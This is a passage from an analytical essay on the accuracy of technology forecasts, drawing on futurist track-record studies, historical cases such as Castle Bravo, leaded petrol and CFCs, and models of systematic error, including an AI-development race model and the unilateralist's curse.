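Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out overall and still follow a pattern. In 1978 Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, said that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this claim, known as Amara's law, is true, the direction of the error depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. The law would also fit the delayed productivity gains from general-purpose technologies.

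If the law applies to dates as well as effects, the dates in short-range forecasts should be too early and those in long-range forecasts too late. The errors in fifty forecasts of each kind, all wrong by five years, would average zero, so the overall balance that Fye and colleagues found is compatible with the law. Mullins plotted timing errors against forecast length and saw no such pattern, but her shortest forecasts were made ten years ahead, so she had no short-range forecasts to compare with the long-range ones.

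How well people predict when a technology will arrive is a poor guide to how well they predict its effects. Someone could correctly predict the year in which most homes would have a computer and still be quite wrong about what people would do with it. None of these studies is a proper test, which would need predictions of a technology's effects over, say, two years and thirty years, and an agreed way to measure those effects.

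The law is also hard to refute, because it sets no boundary between the short run and the long run. A technology that has disappointed for fifteen years may not have reached its long run yet. The law seems to describe only technologies that eventually succeed. Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead, a long run by most standards, and they overestimated hibernation and nuclear mining. The law may well be right about computers, but anyone who applies it to a new technology has to assume that the technology will succeed as computers did.

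### Half right or nearly all wrong?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, partly because he was relying on long-range forecasts of AI. He worked with Arb Research, a small research group, to grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and became famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein closer to 35%. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad but the three writers' overall record was fine.

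The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict on a different group. He graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, leaving out several whose predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of forecasters. Neither man chose them for their accuracy, but a list of famous futurists probably favours people who make bold public claims. Luu thinks most of them understood their subjects superficially and relied on a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth. He also looked at some forecasters he remembered as good, and admits this selection was not independent. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 bets out of 23. Caplan mostly bets against other people's extravagant claims, which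 is a reliable way to win but would never have predicted a major change until it was already very likely. A hit rate therefore depends on the difficulty of the predictions as well as the forecaster's skill. Karnofsky had graders rate difficulty, but he admits no clear benchmark separates a good record from a bad one.

Measured accuracy depends just as much on the grading rule. Luu applied two rules to nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Graded strictly as written, the predictions earned 4.5 points out of nine (50%). When Luu gave credit for getting the general direction right, they earned seven or eight (78% or 89%).

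Arb Research sorted predictions into unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. According to Luu, Karnofsky then left out the middle group. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count near misses as wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, with 30 right, 30 wrong, 25 near misses and 15 ambiguous, Karnofsky's method gives an accuracy of 30 out of 60, or 50%, while Luu's gives 30 out of 85, or 35%. Counting near misses as right would give 55 out of 85, or 65%.

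Luu would also refuse to score some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent. He objects that this only extrapolates an existing trend.

The two also disagree about Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and Karnofsky concluded that 12% were true. Luu points out that 12% was the share of votes for "true", not the share of predictions. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105 averages were closest to "true". Luu is right about the distinction. If one volunteer in eight had rated every prediction true and the others had rated none true, about 12% of the votes would be for "true" without a majority rating any prediction true. But Luu's method can be too strict. If seven people rate a prediction true and three rate it weakly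 false, the average is 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true" despite the clear majority for "true".

Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above his futurists under stricter grading. But the size of a score means little on its own. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, while Luu counted four correct predictions out of 59 in a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for that figure.

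### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such studies how far to trust long-range forecasts, but he learned little. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins had the same difficulty with another 1964 forecast, that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so her researchers assumed they were probably misreading the forecast.

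Forecasters have also seldom said how confident they were. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. Even when forecasters did state a probability, Mullins discarded most of that information by treating any chance of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen. Someone who gave ten events a 60% chance each and saw six of them happen would be perfectly calibrated, but Mullins would still count four failures.

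Muehlhauser's third complaint is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can be right very often by predicting only the obvious, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To judge whether Kahn and Wiener did well, we would need to know what other informed people expected in 1967, or what simply extending existing trends would have predicted. Nobody collected such estimates at the time. Muehlhauser adds that few of the forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate, since they could not expect anyone to check.

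He advises against drawing major conclusions even from the study his own organisation commissioned. One problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1972 was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. With a margin of 8.4 years, it would count as correct whether the level reached 380 in 1992 or in 2008. Those dates imply very different rates of growth, and a government planning for one would be badly prepared for the other.

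### Arrival is not effect

Most of these studies check whether a predicted development happened, and some check when. They rarely examine its effects on society. Mullins excludes statements of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody can verify them, but claims about a technology's effects usually take that form. Her sample does include forecasts about the economy, which were the least successful of all at 18%, but predicting economic growth is different from predicting how a particular invention will affect it.

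A forecaster can be right about a technology and wrong about its consequences. Dixon, one of Luu's futurists, was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper. He wrongly expected homes to have many of them as a result, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. A study that graded only his price forecast would rate him as accurate.

In the online post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression that futurists have been fairly good at foreseeing what would become technically feasible, but often too optimistic about when, and that they have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. He thinks educated opinion in general has almost always greatly underestimated what would be feasible. He formed these impressions by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention, and he says a systematic survey would be better.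 His view that futurists often expect things too soon seems to conflict with the balanced errors that Fye and colleagues and Mullins found, although the predicted events that never happened might account for the difference.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is a rare study that scores predictions about the effects of technology. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself. Forecasters' general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and their knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it.

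This is the closest that any of these studies comes to Garrett's claim, but it doesn't establish a bias. Effects may be harder to predict only because they depend on what millions of people choose to do, and the errors may fall in every direction. Wise's results are slight evidence that they do. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. Predictions of no change should have been more accurate if Americans had generally expected too much change, and less accurate if they had expected too little.

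## What did past societies get wrong about powerful technologies?

Wise's scores don't show how people come to misjudge a technology's effects, who could have known better or what harm the mistakes did, so this section looks at five cases, which ended very differently. Two concern nuclear weapons, and the others concern leaded petrol, the refrigerant gases called CFCs, and genetic engineering.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

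Some physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Air is about four-fifths nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei collide so hard that they fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, took the possibility seriously. His colleagues calculated that it could not happen, and the project tested its first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

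Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the best-known version of the calculation in August 1946, a year after the test, as Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with how fast the air would lose it. The main loss is radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so the radiation escapes without heating the surroundings enough to keep the reaction going. The report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

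Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that two nuclei react whenever they touch and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure for the reactions that mattered. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at a temperature of roughly 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to that temperature would take the complete fission of over a million kilograms of bomb material, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the New Mexico test.

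This kind of estimate is an upper bound, and it can be right even when its inputs are badly wrong. If nitrogen nuclei fuse ten times less readily than Konopinski and his colleagues assumed, their conclusion is even safer. But a bound covers only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of. The three men admitted a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

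The survival of the atmosphere is weak evidence that they had reasoned well, since a lucky guess would have had the same result. Better evidence came in 1979, when two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory worked out what a self-sustaining explosion would require. They ruled it out for the air, and found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, along with a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever tested.

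### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, between two and three times what its designers expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers assumed lithium-7 would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. The tritium fuses with deuterium, which releases energy and a fast neutron. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. But a fast enough neutron breaks up lithium-7 too, producing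 tritium and a slower neutron that can go on to break up lithium-6.

The lithium-7 reaction is real, but it probably doesn't explain Bravo's unexpectedly high yield. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, the estimated likelihood that a fast neutron would produce tritium from it rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the original calculations may have poorly described how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but they think the true cause may never be fully understood. They don't publish the simulations, so outsiders cannot check them. Even so, agreement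 between two laboratories is better evidence than an anecdote that insiders and historians have repeated for decades.

The anecdote has become a stock lesson. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which discusses whether courts should stop physics experiments that might destroy the world, uses Bravo to show how a model can fail by leaving something out. Bravo does show this, though its fallout is a better example.

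Within hours of the Bravo test, radioactive debris fell on inhabited atolls to the east, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, reject the idea that the unexpectedly high yield was to blame. The bomb's designers had calculated that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely, and had told the test's scientific leaders so eleven days before. The task force based its safety measures on the highest possible yield, not the expected one. A smaller explosion would not have spared the islands. The cloud from a 7-megaton test in April was 94,000 feet high and, within ten minutes, 45 miles wide, not very different from Bravo's.

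The forecasters for the Bravo test did not adequately allow for fallout from the head of the mushroom cloud. In an explosion of this size, the stem is in the lower atmosphere and the head, which held most of the debris, is in the stratosphere. Winds at that height carried the debris to the north of the atolls, and some of it fell on them. The available surface test, a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert, was little help because Bravo was about 13,600 times as powerful. Analysts scaled up the Nevada fallout pattern by the cube root of that ratio, making every distance about 24 times longer. Even with the correct yield, this method placed the inhabited atolls far outside the dangerous area.

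Some of the harm came from risks the planners understood. They knew that an explosion over land lifts heavy particles that soon fall back to earth. To reduce fallout, they fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, but they put Bravo on a reef because their instruments needed solid ground. Dropping it from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but they would have lost most of the measurements they wanted from the test. The general in charge also had orders not to begin before 1 March, although the winds would have been somewhat better a day or two earlier.

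Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency. They wrote partly to defend the task force against what they call legend, so their account of its motives deserves some caution. Their verdict on the fallout forecast is more credible because it counts against the people they are defending. According to Los Alamos, the outcry over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

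### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking, which happens when fuel in the cylinder ignites at the wrong moment. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died, some in violent delirium, after breathing fumes of the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales the following spring, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

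During and around the conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The industry answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that the country needed the fuel. Both statements fairly described what was then known, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

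A committee of experts then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. This was a reasonable reading of its data, but the study could hardly have found the worst harm, which turned out to be damage to the brains of children who took in small amounts for years. The study lasted a few months and looked for signs of poisoning in grown men. The committee did caution that longer exposure might cause chronic illness, and it urged the government to keep investigating.

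The government did not follow this advice. For about forty years, most research on the subject came from a laboratory that the lead and motor industries paid for. In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States had already begun to reduce lead in petrol by then, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

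Henderson and Hamilton were right about the direction of the effect, though nobody in 1925 could have known its size. The committee's caution shows that the authorities knew their evidence was thin. Their worst mistake was treating a provisional answer as final after 1926.

### CFCs

Midgley also helped cause the second harm. In 1928 he and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators, which then used toxic or flammable gases such as sulphur dioxide. CFCs don't burn, aren't poisonous at ordinary concentrations and react with almost nothing. They made refrigerators much safer, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

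Their stability caused the trouble. Because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that same light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this argument in 1974. A year earlier, the scientist James Lovelock had reported finding a CFC throughout the air over the Atlantic and said it posed no conceivable hazard. His measurement was right, and the gas was harmless where he found it.

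The size of the threat remained uncertain after the warning. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose to more than 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that about 40% of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. As with Bravo's fallout, forecasters had missed a process in the stratosphere and underestimated the damage.

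The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required a cut of only about half, and over the next five years they strengthened it into a complete phase-out. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the treaty, but scientists have measured both the ozone hole and the fall in CFC levels since the 1990s.

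### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. One of them, Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until they had discussed the dangers.

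About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met for that purpose in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nobody there had evidence that recombinant organisms were dangerous or could show that they were safe. The participants decided that most work could resume under precautions that matched the guessed risk of each experiment. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed rules in 1976.

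The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease, few of whom had been at Asilomar, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become a germ that causes epidemics. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Human insulin, the first medicine made with the technique, went on sale in the same period.

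An accident would have been unlikely even without the rules, because after they were relaxed, work with recombinant DNA grew enormously under much weaker precautions and the feared epidemics still did not come. But the scientists at Asilomar had not necessarily miscalculated, since they may have thought the danger unlikely all along. The pause delayed some research by several months, and the strictest rules delayed some experiments by a few years. The meeting also set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so its good record covers little beyond laboratory accidents.

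### Which kind of error?

None of the five cases turns on when a technology would arrive. The errors concern effects and response, and the two often come together.

| Case | Effects | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Judged correctly | No error in going ahead on this ground |
| Castle Bravo | Yield and fallout underestimated | Some protection traded for measurements |
| Leaded petrol | Underestimated by officials, though not by their critics | The main error: a provisional answer became permanent |
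| CFCs | Unforeseen until 1974, then still underestimated | Slow at first, then effective |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps overestimated | Cautious, then relaxed as evidence came in |

By the earlier criterion, a misjudgement is significant if better knowledge would have changed what people did. CFCs clearly qualify, since governments gave them up once they knew the harm. Bravo does too, because the task force would have had to evacuate the atolls first or change the test. Recombinant DNA also qualifies, although there people overestimated the danger, and with better knowledge biologists would have had no reason to pause. Leaded petrol is harder to judge, because better knowledge in 1925 would have strengthened the critics' case, but a profitable industry would still have opposed them.

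In three of the four significant errors, societies leaned towards fearing the technology too little. This is not evidence of a bias, because the five cases were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, and a different five could have reversed the balance.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The best known of the larger collections is *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body, on hazards that societies were slow to deal with. The first volume (2001) contains 14 case studies by invited experts, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second (2013) adds 20 more, according to IISD (2013), a sustainable development research institute. Needleman co-wrote the second volume's chapter on leaded petrol.

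The detailed case histories establish that leaded petrol was not an isolated case. Repeatedly, someone raised a credible alarm years before anyone with power acted on it. But the editors selected hazards that had already proved harmful, so the volumes cannot show how often alarms are justified. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that most of the cases are false negatives, meaning that early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. For the first volume, the editors had looked for false alarms and invited industry to propose some, but they found none they considered suitable.

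Critics of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a serious danger, think this picture is one-sided. They argue that regulators often act against tiny or imaginary risks. Irish Environment lists their terms for such cases, including "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths".

*Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, gathered from the science policy literature and interviews with experts on regulation. It classed four as real false alarms: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food (with respect to consumers' health only), and the response to a maize disease called southern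 corn leaf blight. It concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the figure depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the rest. Some of the alleged false alarms concerned real risks and clearly don't belong in the count. Others went into a category for questions on which "the jury is still out". A harmless substance can stay in that category almost indefinitely, because no study can prove that it never hurts anyone. A third group of alarms never led to regulation. Hansen and colleagues had good reason to exclude these, since they were studying mistaken regulation, but a groundless scare is a misjudgement of a technology's effects even if the government ignores it.

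The 88 cases were not a representative sample either, because they were examples that critics of regulation had publicised, and those critics may have picked vivid cases over sound ones. The review therefore shows that most of the famous false alarms were bad examples. It provides little evidence about obscure ones, such as a chemical that a cautious regulator kept off the market forty years ago and that nobody has studied since.

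### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The two collections contain 34 late lessons and four accepted false alarms. They come from different searches with different rules for what counts, so the share of late lessons in the combined total, about nine in ten, is not a meaningful estimate of how often societies fear too little.

Such a figure could be far off. Suppose a country adopts 1,000 new technologies and 40 of them do serious harm.

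| | Someone gave an early warning | Nobody did | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seriously harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not seriously harmful | 270 | 690 | 960 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 technologies drew early warnings, and that 40 did serious harm, including 30 of those that drew warnings. A historian who studies only the harmful technologies will find that warnings preceded 75% of them, and may well conclude that society should have listened. Yet only 10% of the warnings were right. A government assessing a new warning needs to know how often warnings prove right, which it can't learn from books about disasters because they leave out the false alarms. Leaded petrol was a harmful technology that drew early warnings, while CFCs did harm without them. The fears about recombinant DNA and about an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere were false alarms. The largest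 group, the 690 technologies that worried nobody and did no serious harm, hardly ever gets a chapter in a book.

Adding more famous cases would not help, since they would come from the same few categories. To calculate a rate, somebody would have to list every warning from a particular year, say 1965, whether or not it came true, and then follow them all up. Even this list would leave out CFCs, because nobody was warning about them in 1965.

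## Why might the errors be systematic?

Famous cases can't show how often societies misjudge technologies, but how people make decisions may give us reason to expect more errors in one direction than the other. Scholars have proposed several causes of such a bias. None of them operates everywhere, so it matters when each one doesn't apply.

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published a list of reasons why deliberate actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. People often know too little, and learning more would take time they don't have. They also make mistakes, typically by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Some want an immediate result so much that they ignore the side effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Others act because their values demand it, regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change what people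 do and, as a result, fail to come true.

Merton pointed out that unforeseen consequences need not be bad. Ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions, with some technologies turning out worse than expected and others better. Wanting an immediate result is more likely to produce bias, because someone selling a product has good reason to study its benefits and little reason to study slow harm to strangers. That bias should shrink if the strangers, or an insurer who would have to compensate them, can investigate and object before the product spreads.

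Self-defeating predictions make old forecasts hard to score. Because governments acted on the warnings about CFCs, most of the predicted ozone loss never happened. A historian who compared only the forecast with the outcome would count a successful warning as a false alarm.

### Knowledge that comes too late

The Collingridge dilemma comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. A new technology is easy to change, but by the time its effects are visible, factories, jobs and other technologies depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and one of his examples was leaded petrol, which car makers had designed their engines to use.

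Suppose a city could ban a new kind of vehicle at a cost of £1 million in the first year, and the cost doubles every year as people buy the vehicles and move house to suit them. In the tenth year a ban would cost £512 million. If the city then discovers that the vehicles will do £200 million of damage, it will sensibly keep them. It would have banned them at the start had it known, but the original mistake is now permanent because correcting it would cost more than the damage.

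The dilemma is a better explanation of why errors persist than of why people make them. It can also preserve excessive caution. A country that wrongly rejects a technology may, thirty years later, have no engineers who could build it. The dilemma favours the error of adopting harmful technologies over that of missing useful ones only where people adopt technologies before studying their effects.

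The dilemma doesn't always hold, because some effects show up within weeks and some technologies remain easy to change even when they are widely used. CFCs were in millions of refrigerators by the 1980s, but a fairly small number of chemical companies made them and could switch to substitutes.

Collingridge himself proposed relying less on forecasts and choosing technologies that people can correct. A country that needs more electricity could build one huge power station over ten years or ten small ones in succession. If demand turns out lower than expected after four years, the country building small stations can stop with little waste, while the other has a half-finished plant. He therefore favoured small units, short construction times, several competing designs and close monitoring to catch errors early.

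This is good advice where it can be followed, but flexibility usually has drawbacks. Ten small stations may produce more expensive electricity than one large one. The advice also doesn't work for anything that spreads by copying. It is harder for a country to recall an organism that breeds in the wild, or a design that thousands of people have downloaded, than to close a power station.

### Racing with open eyes

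A developer may also be unwilling to take precautions because doing so would let a rival overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

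The simplest version assumes that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all teams start with the same safety level and one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε, three quantities determine whether the cut pays:

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because with probability s the winner's AI works, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e.
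- The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain, ε × se/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. This gives

s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if μ/(en) is greater than 1. At this level no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

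| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every column, although adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. Knowledge also increases the danger, which is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case where teams lack this knowledge, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would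 be to build.

The teams in this model, like the two racing countries in the earlier example, don't underestimate the danger. Their error is in how they respond to it. To correct it, they would need to merge, trust each other more or agree on a minimum level of safety that each could check.

The danger also disappears in the simplest version of the model if μ is at least en, which means that skill matters so much that a team gains little by skimping on safety. The model's numbers deserve little weight, because it assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster and that every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so a team has no reason to cut it.

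### One optimist is enough

Even without rivalry, a society can act more rashly than its average member would. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge independently whether some step is a good idea. If any one of them can take the step alone, the most optimistic person can take it even when everyone else thinks it is a mistake.

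Suppose that the step is harmful and each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten people and a 5% chance of error each, this is about 40%, as with the ten rival builders of ASI earlier. The chance of error depends on how bad the step is. If its true value is −1 and people's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the value positive. With four such people, the chance that somebody acts is about one half.

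Scatter in people's opinions can become bias in what a society does. If individual errors fall equally on both sides of the truth, averaging the estimates would remove most of them. But when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts on its highest estimate of the benefit, which tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one, Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

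People who recognise the problem can correct for it by demanding more evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model with two people, each should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

The curse works in reverse when anyone can block a step. If a useful treaty needs ten signatures and each government has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as a real example. The same spread of opinions can produce too much boldness or too much caution, depending on whether the rules let one party act alone or block the others.

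The calculation also assumes independent errors. If all ten people rely on the same study, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful step stays at 5%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

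The historical record does not clearly support more conformity. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. Many inventions that people now value began with somebody who ignored the majority. A rule that stopped Austin might also have stopped some of those inventors, so the case for restraint is strongest where a mistake would be large and hard to undo.

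### When the safety argument is wrong

Before a society takes a dangerous step, experts may calculate that the risk is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that such a figure is usually too low, because it leaves out the chance that the experts' argument is flawed.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

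P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk if it's wrong is one in ten thousand. The first part is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, so the total is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The paper's own example uses one in a thousand for both unknowns and arrives at one in a million.

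The chance that a scientific argument contains an error is probably at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, concluded that a year of operation carried a risk of disaster of less than two in a billion. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk it calculated.

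The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the total in the first example only doubles, to about two in a billion. The risk may be low because the conclusion of a bad argument can still be true, and people may have other reasons to think that nothing will go wrong. The formula therefore can't be used to establish how dangerous an experiment is, but it does show that a very small figure should not settle the matter by itself. For example, one physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the chance that some physicist has made a mistake is certainly greater.

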